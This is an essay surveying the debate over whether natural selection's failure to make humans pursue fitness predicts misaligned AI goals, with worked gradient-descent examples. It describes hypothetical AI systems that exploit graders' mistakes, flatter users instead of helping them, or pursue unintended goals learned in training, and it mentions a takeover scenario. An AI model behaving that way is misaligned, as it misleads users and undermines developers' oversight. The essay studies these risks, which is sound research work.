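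That answer depends on treating the toxin as the goal. If the goal is to leave more descendants than rival bacteria do, producing the toxin and abandoning it are two ways of reaching it, like two tactics in Go. The commenter made the same point about the moths. A breeder may choose the colour first, on a whim, and so decide which moths reproduce, whereas in nature birds and soot determine which moths survive, and the favoured colour follows from that. Survival and reproduction are then a more stable description of what selection favours than colour is. Another commenter observed that selecting for long fur in the cold and short fur in the heat is the same as selecting for one rule, "long fur if cold, otherwise short", and that some animals follow such rules.

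Biologists can therefore describe the same history as selection for fitness, for caring about one's children or for a long list of conditional traits. Sotala prefers the descriptions under which humans still do what selection favoured. But if several descriptions fit equally well, a pessimist can say that this ambiguity is the problem. There was the same ambiguity for the agent trained in mazes where every door was red, even though the reward never changed.

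Sotala eventually conceded the weaker argument, that a drive keeps operating once it exists, whatever its original use, and that an AI which pursues a goal in one setting may not pursue it in a very different one. He rejects the stronger claim that human behaviour has become almost unrecognizable by the standard of what selection favoured. That claim would be needed to conclude that an AI's behaviour will become almost unrecognizable too, and his evidence about families is a reasonable answer to it.

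### The offer of replacement

In 2022 Soares argued through a series of imagined offers that people do not aim at fitness. Someone offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery and art with a mechanism that serves the same survival function by calculation. The mechanism would account for longer-term effects than your evolved tastes do. If you worry that losing your taste for art would put off potential partners, the person will make you just enough more attractive to compensate. Soares would refuse, and he expects most people would too.

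In his last and most extreme offer, you die now, and something made of your atoms replaces you and spreads your genes as effectively as anything made of those atoms could. A being that cared only about fitness would find this nearly the best offer it could receive, but it sounds abhorrent to most people. Soares says that he would gladly let something replace him if it would pursue what he values. If so, he at least is not objecting simply because he does not want to die.

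The offer tests what people want, which we can't learn from the size of the human population. It is also consistent with specialist opinion. Since the late 1980s, evolutionary psychologists following Leda Cosmides and John Tooby have rejected the idea that animals and people decide by maximizing fitness. They describe minds as sets of adaptations that respond to food, mates, children and kin.

Soares distinguished this from a second claim, that an AI which valued goodness only as much as people value fitness would produce a future of little worth. The thought experiment does not establish the second claim. People love their children and would probably still love them if the children gave up their genomes. Soares takes this to suggest that love and fitness would diverge further as people gained more options. A more hopeful reader could point out that the parents in his example still love their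 children. An AI with a similarly partial attachment to people might look after them or replace them with something it liked better, depending on exactly what it valued.

### Present wants and future power

In the dialogue with Cannell, TekhneMakre thinks that people already want things other than fitness and will score very low on it once they have the power to get what they want. They might, for example, move their minds into computers and leave DNA behind. Cannell calls this argument circular. In his view, a forecast that humans will fail evolution cannot be evidence that AI will fail humans, because nobody has observed either outcome. He adds that even calling the present abundance of human DNA temporary assumes the conclusion.

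His charge holds against part of the defence. No one has seen human beings with the power to abandon biology, and their choices might surprise TekhneMakre. Observers might not even agree on whether those choices were a failure by evolution's standard. If future people copy their genetic information into computers and run it in simulations, that is a failure if the standard is the survival of DNA molecules, but it might be a success if the standard is the survival of the information. The history of selection doesn't settle which standard to use.

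TekhneMakre's claim about present wants does not have this weakness. People say what they want now, and some say they hope to see the end of reproduction by DNA. Many have sex but take care to avoid having children they could afford to raise. TekhneMakre asked whether people could have left more descendants if they had merely tried, and many plainly could have. Cannell replied that the reason someone fails to reproduce makes no difference to natural selection. That is correct when measuring reproductive success, but the reason matters a great deal when asking what the person was trying to do.

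The historical record is weaker evidence for the pessimist's view on timing. Soares had written that an AI's good behaviour would fail "in the same stroke" as its abilities leapt forward. Human abilities have grown enormously since farming began, and the population has grown with them, so a divergence in goals did not quickly become a disaster by evolution's measure. Cannell's critic in the comment thread described two possibilities that both fit this growth. Human drives may be sturdy enough to serve fitness however powerful people become, or they may serve it only while people remain fairly weak and their surroundings fairly familiar. Cannell argued that selection would favour people who want many children, but that would take generations, and technology may change human life faster.

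TekhneMakre changed position on the word "misaligned". Evolution neither plans nor cares about the long-run future, so it has no goals, and strictly speaking humans cannot be misaligned with it. TekhneMakre proposed the term "selection-misalignment" for what happened instead, which is that a process selects strongly for X and produces a capable planner that pursues Y. Ordinary misalignment requires a maker with goals of its own, as AI developers have. On this view, human evolution is an example of selection-misalignment but not of a maker losing control of its creation. Soares had already granted that evolution cannot want anything, but this did little to reassure him, since an AI might regard its makers' muddled wishes as no more binding on it than evolution is on humans.

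## What natural selection and gradient descent need to have in common

Some defenders of the evolution analogy say it needs only for natural selection and gradient descent to both be blind local searches that reward behaviour without specifying the inner workings that produce it. They are answering the objection that, even if natural selection selected for one thing and produced human minds that want another, it is too unlike gradient descent for the case to matter. Natural selection works on populations over millions of years, through DNA, sex and death, while gradient descent is a calculation that a company runs on its computers for a few months.

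A search is local if it makes small changes to an existing design, and blind if it keeps changes that help now regardless of their later effects. It leaves the inner workings open if it scores designs only by their results. Natural selection favors an animal that feeds its young out of affection and one that does so to spread its genes equally if they raise the same number of young. Likewise, the error in gradient descent depends only on a network's outputs, so two networks that give the same answers to every training example have the same error, however they arrive at those answers.

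### A fictional pessimist's version

In *The Standard Analogy* (2024), a dialogue by Zack Davis, the fictional pessimist Doomimir Doomovitch states this defence clearly while arguing with an optimist, Simplicia Optimistovna. Doomimir's lines are Davis's version of the pessimist's case, not statements by Yudkowsky or Soares.

Doomimir says AI has improved because companies applied more computing power to general-purpose optimization, not because anyone came to understand thought. In his view, gradient descent has in effect done the engineering, and nobody knows what program it has built inside the network. He cites evolution because it is the only known case of an outer optimizer producing general intelligence. He grants that evolution differs from gradient descent but adds, "I don't think the differences are relevant to the morals I draw."

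He also mentions cases in which selective breeding went wrong. Selecting insects for small populations led them to eat larvae instead of breeding less. Selecting the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop produced aggressive hens that made their neighbours less productive. In both cases, the breeders chose what to measure, but that didn't determine how the animals would score well.

Simplicia agrees that it is foolish to expect a mind to want whatever its training rewards, but she denies that this makes the outcome unpredictable. She argues that breeders might have foreseen the trouble if they had considered which changes were easiest for an insect or a hen. She also describes a network trained to do modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Researchers who examined its inner workings found a real algorithm for modular addition, so in that case the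 network did learn what it was trained to do.

Doomimir accepts the example. He even guesses that the shortest program that does such sums correctly for every number up to 10¹⁰⁰ would also do them correctly for larger numbers. But he says this is a fact about one set of training problems, one set of test problems and one search method, which tries the shortest programs first. He doesn't think it follows that an AI trained to be kind will be kind.

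This answer weakens his earlier remark. If the outcome depends on the training problems, the test problems and the search method, differences between natural selection and gradient descent could well affect it. Human history may still refute the general rule, but Doomimir cannot assume that these differences don't affect how often the rule fails.

### Selection as a gradient step

Oliver Sourbut tried to make the resemblance between natural selection and gradient descent exact. He imagined a parent that splits into a perfect copy and a mutant. Only one of them becomes the next parent, and the fitter one has the better chance. In his model, mutations are tiny and equally likely in every direction.

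The gradient of fitness is the direction in which fitness rises fastest. For every mutation that deviates to one side of this direction, an equally likely and equally fit mutation deviates to the other side by the same amount, so the sideways movements cancel on average. Movements along the gradient do not cancel, because mutations that raise fitness are selected more often than those that lower it. The average step therefore points along the gradient, although no part of the process calculates it.

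The same idea gives a simple formula for a large population. Suppose that offspring vary around a mean m in a normal distribution with variance s², and that an individual with the value x reproduces in proportion to its fitness. Let f(x) be the logarithm of that fitness. If s is small, f is nearly a straight line over the range in which most of the offspring fall. Multiplying a normal curve by the exponential of a straight line gives another normal curve of the same width, with its mean moved, so

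new mean ≈ m + s² f′(m)

This is the rule for gradient descent, with minus log fitness as the error and s² as the step size.

For example, let log fitness be −(x − 3)²/2, so the best value of x is 3. The population starts with a mean of 1, where the slope of log fitness is 2. If s is 0.1, then s² is 0.01, and selection moves the mean by about 0.01 × 2 = 0.02, close to the exact shift of 0.0198. The match with gradient descent depends on small mutations. If s is 1, the formula gives a shift of 2, straight to the best value, but the true shift is 1.

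In *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic reported that a class of evolutionary algorithms (programs that search by mutation and selection) is equivalent to SGD in the limit. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the common version of gradient descent that estimates each step from a small random sample of the training data. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, went further in a comment on Soares's *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023). He called SGD "perfectly equivalent" to a genetic search with infinitesimal mutations and infinitely many samples per generation, and offered to write out a proof.

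### The assumptions and the objections to them

Sourbut listed six simplifying assumptions and said that none of them is wholly true of real natural selection.

| Assumption | What happens in nature |
|---|---|
| The fitness of each genome stays fixed | It changes with the climate, rivals and other members of the species |
| A genome is a fixed-length list of continuous numbers | DNA is a sequence of separate units |
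| Mutations are equally likely in every direction | Some kinds of change are more likely than others |
| Mutations are infinitesimally small | They are small but finite |
| Only a parent and its offspring compete | Large populations carry many mutations at once |
| Lineages do not exchange genes | Sex recombines genes, and some organisms acquire them from unrelated ones |

Mutations that favour certain directions are a large departure from ordinary gradient descent, because the average step no longer follows the gradient. Suppose two traits would improve fitness equally, but one varies with s = 0.1 and the other with s = 0.01. By the formula above, selection changes the first trait a hundred times as fast. A changing fitness function is another large departure. Sourbut compared it to self-play, in which an AI system trains against copies of itself and so faces opponents that improve as it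 does.

He could drop the last two assumptions together. If genes mix freely throughout a population, each mutation eventually spreads to everyone or disappears, more or less independently of the others. The population then moves by the sum of many small steps. This works only if the population never splits into separate species.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist objected to that requirement and to the word "equivalent". The writer expected a population on a neural network's complicated error surface to split quickly into separate lineages, which would resemble many runs of gradient descent rather than one. Sourbut agreed that species formation sets natural evolution apart but thought it irrelevant to what trained networks are like. Sourbut's view seems reasonable if the question is whether any one lineage can end up with unintended goals.

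Another objection concerned the size of each step. In gradient descent, the developer chooses a number and multiplies the gradient by it, while in Sourbut's model the multiplier can depend on how steep the slope is. Sourbut considered this difference minor because engineers use many variants of gradient descent that also alter the step. nostalgebraist replied that engineers keep inventing variants because the differences matter, with some training much faster and some finding solutions with different characteristics. The population formula avoids part of the problem, since its multiplier is s² on every slope as long as s stays small and constant.

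The randomness differs too. If two parameters have no effect on the error on average, but each training example pushes both up or both down, SGD will move them together. In Sourbut's model they drift independently, because only average fitness affects which mutants survive. nostalgebraist added that the main result is not very surprising, because fitness is the only thing in the model that distinguishes one direction from another, so the average step could hardly follow anything but the fitness slope. By that standard, nearly any method that relies only on slopes would count as equivalent to gradient descent.

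Sourbut conceded that he had not shown the noise to be the same in both processes, but he maintained that natural selection and gradient descent are closely related. In his retrospective, he wrote that he had never thought the main lesson needed mathematical support. That lesson is that selecting for success at something need not produce a mind that wants it. For more specific predictions, he expected direct evidence about AI to displace the analogy quite easily.

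### The hyperparameters objection

In a 2023 post, Soares repeated the analogy to explain why he expects an AI to care about things that merely accompanied reward during training. He stressed how specific the resulting preferences can be, using the example that people like ice cream frozen but not melted.

A commenter, 1a3orn, objected that "evolution does not grow minds, it grows hyperparameters for minds". Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose before training, such as the size of a network or the size of each step. The objection is a short version of Pope's two-level account, with genes supplying the settings. 1a3orn thought this description of evolution makes misalignment look much less likely.

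Sourbut's mathematical result does not answer 1a3orn's question about what the two searches change, because it only compares how they move. Sourbut accepted this distinction in his retrospective, where he wrote that genomes are more like hyperparameters, reward models or training schedules than like complete minds.

1a3orn also asked why people push so hard to call both natural selection and gradient descent "optimization" and then draw conclusions about one from the other. Another participant warned that such conclusions require shared causes, not just a shared label. Pope's reply to Mowshowitz makes the same point with causal graphs. According to a third comment, gradient descent directly adjusts a mind's associations and reflexes, so anyone who controls the training data can shape them as desired.

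One commenter replied that the hyperparameters objection is a nitpick because evolution still supports the weak claim, but rejected the argument that AIs will be misaligned simply because humans are. In this version, the analogy only draws attention to features of AI training that could cause trouble, which people can then study without thinking about evolution. That answers the charge of reasoning from a label, but the case for pessimism then rests on evidence about training.

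Sourbut thought the claim that developers can mould a network directly was much too strong. Many companies first train a reward model, a separate network that learns to predict which answers people will prefer, and then use its scores to train the system that talks to users. The reward model resembles the inborn parts of a brain, and the system trained on its scores resembles the parts that learn. He called such comparisons loose but not baseless.

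Byrnes did not find the evolution analogy useful either. In his reply, he replaced evolution with an imaginary designer called Ev, who wanted humans to spread their genes. She gave them a powerful learning algorithm and sensible rewards, such as pain for injuries and pleasure for sugar when hungry. She tested and adjusted the design on the savannah, then left them alone for 100,000 years. Their descendants care about tattoos and the position of Jupiter, take drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them, and explore imaginary worlds in video games.

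Byrnes compares Ev to the programmers, learning within a lifetime to AI training, and adults to the resulting AIs. He therefore accepts that evolution supplied only the settings and rewards, and points out that AI developers supply those too. This makes the hyperparameters objection less reassuring than 1a3orn suggested. But the story depends heavily on Ev's long absence, which Byrnes includes because he expects that some AIs will eventually invent technologies and act on their own judgement without detailed human approval.

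The strength of the objection also depends on how much of the adult mind genes determine. Byrnes, answering the LessWrong question *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), said that evolution mostly designs a learning algorithm. He contrasted this with the view of the psychologist Steven Pinker and of Cosmides and Tooby, who give learning a smaller role. He placed Yudkowsky and Soares nearer to their view. If learning does have a smaller role, selection shapes human desires more directly than 1a3orn supposed, and natural selection is a closer match for gradient descent.

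### Predictions other than doom

1a3orn also questioned whether the analogy predicts anything about AI except disaster. If it cannot help an engineer choose between two versions of gradient descent, it is not clear why anyone should trust what it implies about an AI's goals.

Thomas Kwa answered by listing parallels. Networks can fit their training data too closely, much as species can become so specialized that they do badly in other environments. A network that learns a second task often loses what it needed for the first, just as species lose structures that a new environment makes useless. Training a network to resist deliberately misleading inputs generally makes it worse at ordinary ones, much as antibiotic-resistant bacteria compete poorly with normal bacteria when no antibiotic is present.

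These parallels are real but easy to find after the fact. 1a3orn gave more weight to successful predictions made in advance, and argued that brains have a better record than evolution. Neuroscience has inspired several features of neural networks, including convolutional networks for images and replaying past experiences during training. 1a3orn knew of no comparable contribution from evolution. Kwa replied that this test favours brains because it counts publishable design ideas and leaves out the more general facts that evolution might predict.

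One participant urged Soares to either answer the analogy's critics or stop using it, noting that Byrnes had published a detailed case against it more than two years earlier. Another defended its use, arguing that humans are the only known human-level agents and natural selection is the only process known to have produced them. This argument was stronger in 2023, because AI systems have since become far more capable and researchers can study their behaviour directly.

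### The same rule with different results

Even if natural selection and gradient descent had the same update rule, they could produce different goals. The rule determines only how a search moves from its current position. The starting point, the training examples, and how each parameter affects behaviour could still differ.

A simplified version of the maze with red doors illustrates this. Let x be how strongly an agent seeks doors and y how strongly it seeks red things. Suppose the agent's network happens to be wired so that its behaviour in training depends on x + 3y. The error is (1 − x − 3y)², and both numbers start at zero. Gradient descent raises y three times as fast as x and stops at x = 0.1 and y = 0.3, where the error is zero. Redness then accounts for 90% of the behaviour. If the wiring had made behaviour depend on 3x + y instead, doors would account for 90%, with the same update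 rule and the same final error.

Selection with tiny, evenly distributed mutations would on average move towards the same two results. So the two processes can match completely even though the goals differ from one network to the next. The example supports the pessimists' weak claim, because a perfect score doesn't show which goal the agent has learned. It doesn't support their strong claim, because nothing in the rule favours the unintended goal.

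Genomes and neural networks affect behaviour in very different ways. 1a3orn argued that this changes what counts as a simple solution. A mutation alters how a protein folds, and the effects on the brain may be extremely hard to compute, but the organism does not have to compute them. Natural selection can therefore favour a change that works through ten million operations in sequence, as long as it uses little of the body's energy. Neural networks tend to learn solutions that need only a short sequence of operations. 1a3orn concluded that expectations about the kinds of minds evolution produces do not carry over to neural networks.

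Another commenter asked whether the analogy would lose its appeal if gradient descent mattered less than the way parameters map to behaviour. Simplicia, Davis's optimist, holds a view of this kind. She says that most random settings of a network's parameters give fairly simple functions, and that training roughly amounts to choosing one of these that fits the data. On her account, the simplest function that predicts text really is a text predictor, not a schemer that happens to predict well. If she is right, the resemblance that Sourbut proved concerns the less important part of the process. Doomimir replies that developers then train the predictor with reinforcement learning, which may change what it has learned.

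### Models that reason before they answer

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, often at great length, before answering. One commenter suggested that these models bring back the two-level structure that Pope considered unique to evolution, with training as the outer process and the chain of reasoning as an inner process that searches for a solution on its own. The commenter thought that very long chains on hard problems came close to meeting Pope's conditions for repeating the human leap.

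Another commenter answered that a chain of reasoning is unlike the life of an organism. Animals don't pass on what they saw or thought to their offspring through their genes, but developers can train a model on its reasoning as well as on its final answer. Each inner learner in the process Pope described also starts from scratch, while a reasoning model starts every chain with what it learned in training, including a representation of human values, and keeps that knowledge when the chain ends.

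The numbers also support this answer. A chain of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) has 12,000 times fewer steps than the 1.2 billion updates Pope estimates for a human brain, and writing a token does not change the model's parameters. The suggestion is stronger against 1a3orn's point about short sequences of operations. A network with 100 layers that writes 100,000 tokens performs ten million layer operations in sequence, the figure 1a3orn used for something evolution could tolerate but neural networks could not.

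The commenter who defended the distinction expected part of it to disappear. Human language is probably not the best medium for every problem, so developers may let models reason in internal numbers that people cannot read. Developers could still reward correct answers, but rewarding or penalizing particular thoughts would be much harder. The reasoning would then be more like an animal's experience, which selection affects only through its results.

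## More information per update and the choice of what to train for

A critic can accept that natural selection and gradient descent search in similar ways and still object that gradient descent puts far more information into the mind it shapes. If selection missed its target because it had little control over the minds it produced, we can learn little from its failure about a method with precise control. Pessimists reply that precise control does not help a developer who has chosen the wrong thing to train for. Yudkowsky and Soares add that people became kind partly because the genome can hold so little information. If so, gradient descent's greater capacity is another reason to worry.

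### The size of the two channels

Natural selection accumulates information in the genome. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each with four possible values, or two bits, which comes to 750 megabytes. In a chatroom conversation with the writer Scott Alexander, *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, Yudkowsky supposed that 90% of the genome is junk and that a tenth of the rest controls the wiring of the brain. That leaves about 7.5 megabytes to set up a brain with 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons.

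Selection also fills this space slowly. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, a page of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, puts the rate at a handful of bits per generation. As a rough guide, choosing one offspring in eight to breed provides three bits, because 2³ = 8. At five bits a generation, selection would need 12 million generations to write 7.5 megabytes. Even a fairly good mutation takes hundreds or thousands of generations to spread through a population, and only then can later mutations reliably build on it.

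Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up about 810 gigabytes, roughly a thousand times the size of the whole human genome and more than 100,000 times Yudkowsky's figure for brain wiring. Gradient descent adjusts all the parameters at every step.

These figures overstate how much a model can learn from one step, because it can't learn more than the data contain. Suppose a batch of training text has a million tokens, and the model's predictions leave an average of two bits of uncertainty about each. The batch then supplies at most two million bits. If selection supplies five bits per generation, that is still 400,000 times as much.

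Pope's objection concerns more than the amount of information in each update. He compares selection's indirect influence on what people value to trying to land a plane at a particular airport by changing only the shape of its fuselage at take-off, without knowing where the airport is. Gradient descent acts on values directly. During training, an AI will also presumably have some concept of what its trainers want, whereas our ancestors had no concept of fitness.

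Pope and Nora Belrose went further in their essay *AI is easy to control*, which put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%. Byrnes quotes it at length in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*. Pope and Belrose's essay claims that gradient descent would break up a secret plan to kill people, because the circuitry behind the plan could instead be used to improve performance. Natural selection is much slower to remove useless parts.

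Byrnes replied that people can have a secret desire for years without their brains overwriting it. He guesses that brains revise desires by a much cruder method than gradient descent. His reply doesn't refute the claim about language models, but he expects the most powerful future systems to learn in a more brain-like way. Such systems might not have the advantage that Pope and Belrose describe.

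Even for language models, their argument applies only to plans that don't improve performance during training. An unintended goal that leads a system to do what its trainers reward does improve performance, so gradient descent would strengthen the circuitry behind it.

### Two goals that agree on every case

More information per update helps gradient descent fit a network more closely to the training signal, but it doesn't help developers choose the examples and the measure of error that make up that signal. Developers can read every parameter after training, but in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* Soares pointed to the huge gap between having these numbers and understanding what goes on inside the network.

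Alexander raised the difficulty with an example. When parents punish a child for stealing, the child learns some mixture of "don't steal" and "don't get caught stealing". If the parents catch every theft, both rules lead to the same behaviour and the same punishments. He asked why an AI should end up with only the second rule when most children learn at least some of the first.

An invented example shows why more bandwidth would not settle the matter. A company wants an assistant that helps its users, and it rewards the answers they approve of. Let h be 1 if an answer helps the user and 0 if it doesn't, and let a be 1 if the user approves and 0 otherwise. The assistant scores each possible answer as uh + va, where u and v are the weights it puts on helping and on approval, and gives the answer with the highest score. Training moves each answer's score towards its reward, which equals a.

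Suppose in every training case users approve of exactly the answers that help them. The error for an approved answer is then (1 − u − v)². A small increase in u reduces this error as much as the same increase in v, so gradient descent always changes the two weights by equal amounts. An assistant that starts with u = 0 and v = 0.2 finishes with u = 0.4 and v = 0.6. One that starts with u = 0.2 and v = 0 finishes with u = 0.6 and v = 0.4. Both reach an error of zero, so no number of further cases of the same kind would change either of them.

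When a user asks for an opinion on a hopeless business plan, the first assistant flatters the user and the second tells the truth. The truthful answer scores u because it helps the user but displeases them, and flattery scores v because it pleases them without helping.

The company could prevent this by adding a case in which a helpful answer displeases the user and still earns a reward of 1. Only u = 1 and v = 0 fit both that case and the others. Bandwidth is an advantage here, because gradient descent can begin acting on the new case at once, while selection might need thousands of generations. But somebody has to know that the unwelcome answer helped. This is the specification problem. The company must be able to state or measure what it wants well enough that training towards it gives the intended result.

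Alexander suggested one way an AI might learn the better rule without such cases. A five-year-old who tries to steal cookies gets caught even when he expects not to. An exception for safe thefts is no use to him, so his brain may settle on a rule against all stealing and never revise it. An AI whose trainers caught every early attempt at cheating might similarly settle on the simpler rule of never cheating. Yudkowsky accepted that a child could learn a rule about coloured buttons in this way, but he thought human brains have innate machinery for dealing with theft and cheating that an AI would lack.

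### Graders who are wrong one time in a hundred

So far the assistant's training signal has been incomplete but never wrong. Now suppose that 99% of the answers that earn a reward both help and please, while the other 1% please without helping. The graders might, for instance, always miss a certain kind of mistake in a subject they know little about. The average error over the rewarded answers is

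0.99(1 − u − v)² + 0.01(1 − v)²

In this example, the model starts as exactly the assistant the company wants, with u = 1 and v = 0, and is trained by gradient descent with a step size of 0.1.

| Steps of training | Weight on helping (u) | Weight on approval (v) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.0100 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.0082 |
| 700 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.0025 |
| 5,000 | 0.01 | 0.99 | under 0.000001 |

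The assistant improves throughout by the company's own measure, but by the end it gives almost no weight to helping. A cruder method that could not detect an error of 1% would have left the good assistant unchanged. The company could also have stopped after 100 steps, but only if it knew that the remaining error came from the graders, not the assistant.

The mistakes have this effect because they follow a pattern. If the graders instead withheld the reward from a random 1% of good answers, the best fit would lower the total of the two weights from 1 to 0.99 without shifting any weight to approval. The example also assumes that the assistant already distinguishes help from approval and can shift smoothly between them. Experiments would need to test whether a real network does this.

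Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, considered the same danger in the *Appendices* to an essay on how ordinary training might lead to an AI takeover. Her imaginary system, Alex, learns to exploit its graders' biases or ignorance. In her view, anyone who expects a powerful model to pass up actions that earn reward is claiming to know a specific way that gradient descent consistently falls short. She would not be reassured until researchers had correctly predicted such shortfalls many times. On this argument, an effective training method is dangerous whenever the reward is faulty.

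Pope partly agrees about where the difficulty lies. He draws the lesson "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions" from his account of how people come to like ice cream. He admits that this may not be easy, because developers often use learned reward functions without knowing exactly what those functions reward. These functions can reproduce systematic mistakes in human judgement and add new ones.

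He also argues that a technique that produced an AI with acceptable values 99% of the time would be very close to a full solution. He says computer security is different because attackers adapt to any defence, whereas gradient descent does not adapt to defeat a technique that worked. That seems right, but his 99% is the share of training runs that succeed. A reward that is right in 99% of cases can still produce the wrong goal in every run, as it does in the table.

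### Friendliness as a compact solution

Yudkowsky and Soares also use the bandwidth objection to support their own case. They argue that our ancestors did better if others in their group took them for good friends. Genes could produce that impression by making people care about their friends, or by making them pretend to care whenever it was useful. Pretending required detailed instructions about when to do it, and selection had few genes in which to encode them, so it produced real friendship, the simpler solution. Yudkowsky and Soares explain honesty in the same way. The genome could not hold complete instructions for lying, and our ancestors had to seem honest long before they were clever enough to judge when a lie was safe.

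In his conversation with Alexander, Yudkowsky described how such a solution might work in the brain. People already predicted one another by running their own brains in a special mode, pretending to be the other person. A very simple addition lets someone feel a little of what the imagined person feels, which is why you wince when somebody else drops a rock on their foot. People with this tendency can more easily work out which favours others would like, and they build up goodwill.

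Suppose, for illustration, that real care takes one kilobyte of genome and a guide to faking it takes 100 kilobytes. At five bits a generation, selection would need 1,600 generations to encode care and 160,000 to encode the guide, even if it acted on nothing else. The batch of training text described earlier supplied up to two million bits, so gradient descent could in principle receive the whole 800,000-bit guide in one step.

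Yudkowsky and Soares support this with a guess about what kind of model results from more information per update. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, each with about four operations that must happen in order, so it can take only about 500 steps in sequence before it produces a token. They picture the model as a huge, overlapping collection of fairly shallow patterns, including patterns of speech and behaviour, with some deeper structures among them. Such a model could learn how friendly people talk in thousands of situations without any single disposition corresponding to friendship. They call this a "wild guess" about models of 2024, and acknowledge that reasoning models take many more steps in sequence and that the systems of August 2025 already seemed less shallow to them.

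The argument has several weaknesses. Pope sees no particular reason to expect natural selection to favour simplicity more than gradient descent does, and he points out that gradient descent is already strongly biased towards simple solutions. His two-level account of evolution also leads him to doubt that the comparison is valid. The genome limits what a brain starts with, but an adult brain holds far more than 7.5 megabytes, which is enough to include a guide to lying. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument therefore works only if the small innate part still influences people strongly after years of learning.

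A narrow genome is also not enough to produce friendliness. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the lion genome is a narrow channel too, yet lions routinely kill other lions' cubs. They attribute human friendship to the genome together with the particular conditions in which our ancestors lived. Yudkowsky described those conditions as repeated dealings among people with imperfect reputations, in a contest between deceivers and detectors that neither side quite won. With so many factors involved, it is hard to say how much the narrow channel contributed.

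Even the existence of the innate circuits is in some doubt. Yudkowsky cited experiments with the Wason selection task, in which people choose which cards to turn over to check a rule. They do badly with an abstract rule, such as that a card with an even number on one face must be red on the other, but much better with the rule that anyone drinking alcohol must be over 18. The conventional explanation is that people have a built-in ability to detect cheats. In a comment on *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, Byrnes suggested that the drinking rule is easier simply because it already makes sense to people. He proposed testing this with a rule about not touching a hot stove, which involves no cheating.

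Another reader tried this on text-davinci-003, a language model from OpenAI. It failed a standard version of the task in all ten tries and got the stove version right in nine of ten. This is slight evidence, since it comes from one model and one rewording. Still, a network with no genes can do better with a familiar rule than an abstract one, so the human result doesn't require an inborn detector. Byrnes remains open to people having one.

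### Whether developers can use a narrow channel too

Alexander asked why engineers could not find out how evolution implemented human morality and design an AI the same way. Yudkowsky answered that gradient descent on a very large network would never produce something like an evolved human with 7.5 megabytes of brain wiring and a childhood.

Several commenters thought this missed the point. One took Alexander to mean that engineers would write the 7.5 megabytes into the training code themselves, where they already specify the network's layout and the conditions that trigger a reward. Another, like Pope, compared the part of the genome that wires the brain to an AI company's training code. If that comparison is right, the contrast between a narrow human channel and a wide AI one largely disappears, because both humans and AIs have a small set of instructions and a much larger amount of learned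 information.

Pessimists can answer that nobody knows what to write. Byrnes, who studies innate human drives, thinks the ones behind compassion are probably equivalent to hundreds of lines of pseudocode, an informal outline of a program. Pope and Belrose had emphasized that these drives are relatively simple. Byrnes replied, "Who cares if there's a simple solution, when we don't know what it is?"

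Even a successful copy of the code might not be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that evolution would produce the same values if it ran again from the level of jellyfish, and they expect biologists to have missed at least one vital cause. So they see little hope in raising AIs in simulated tribes. Their doubt is reasonable, but it supports only the prediction that the result would differ from human friendship, and a different result might still be good enough for people to live with.

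### How much of the analogy this gives up

When Yudkowsky and Soares discuss friendship, they stress how different gradient descent is from natural selection. Elsewhere on the same *If Anyone Builds It* supplement page, they say the two have much in common because both are blind searches. They also caution against biological analogies in general because the two processes are so different, and recommend only specific, narrow ones.

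These statements are consistent if the analogy supports only the weak claim, that divergence is possible. People did diverge, and the size of the genome doesn't change that. But the defence makes it harder to use human history to support the strong claim. If the amount of information per update can determine whether a mind forms real friendships or fakes them, it might also affect whether the mind adopts the goal its trainers intended. Pessimists would need evidence about gradient descent to show that its differences from selection make things worse.

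The argument works better as an answer to optimists who reason that because most people are fairly decent to one another, intelligent minds tend to turn out decent. That conclusion does not follow if human decency depended on a tiny genome and on life among rivals with reputations to protect. The argument therefore removes some favourable evidence about AI without adding any unfavourable evidence.

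### Human text and feedback as a specification

Many critics say that developers do not have to specify human values from scratch, because the training data already contain a great deal about them. Pope argues that how well developers can give a model some tendency depends roughly on how many examples display it. Yudkowsky had said it would be hard to get an AI to copy a strawberry exactly, down to the level of cells, without destroying the world. Pope replied that this is a poor test, because there are almost no examples of people copying strawberries this way and a great many of people acting on human values.

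In *Counting Arguments and AI*, SE Gyges objects to pessimists inferring from the vast range of possible minds and goals that a friendly mind is vanishingly unlikely. Gyges thinks this mistake is similar to that of creationists who calculate the odds against a protein arising at random and ignore how selection builds on proteins that already work. Training starts from human data and existing systems rather than picking a mind at random, and a developer who wanted to keep human concerns out would have to begin by excluding all of language.

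Pope adds that training leaves less freedom than the number of parameters suggests. In one experiment he cites, researchers trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million parameters by adjusting only 40 numbers. He takes this as a sign that networks with similar designs and data end up much alike. That weakens the idea that training with more information per update could lead almost anywhere. But the experiment was about recognizing images, and training can produce a predictable result that the developers didn't want.

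Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a model can learn a great deal about people from text, but deny that it must therefore share what people value. They argue that a system can imitate friendly people without becoming friendly, just as someone can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk. Yudkowsky also argues that the effect of data depends on the system that receives it, and he uses fur as a comparison. Some animals grow thicker coats in cold weather, but only because they have a built-in mechanism that responds to cold. The same weather may do nothing to another species. Likewise, the experiences that make a child kind might have a different effect on a system without a child's innate equipment.

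Pope, the analogy's most detailed critic, holds a view close to the pessimists' weak claim. He thinks that training a network on an objective almost never gives it the goal of maximizing that objective. Language models predict text but show no sign of wanting it to be predictable, just as people do not sit in dark rooms to make their visual surroundings easier to predict. Pope finds this reassuring because it suggests that training produces behaviour without a single-minded drive behind it. Pessimists can reply that it leaves open what a more capable system would want.

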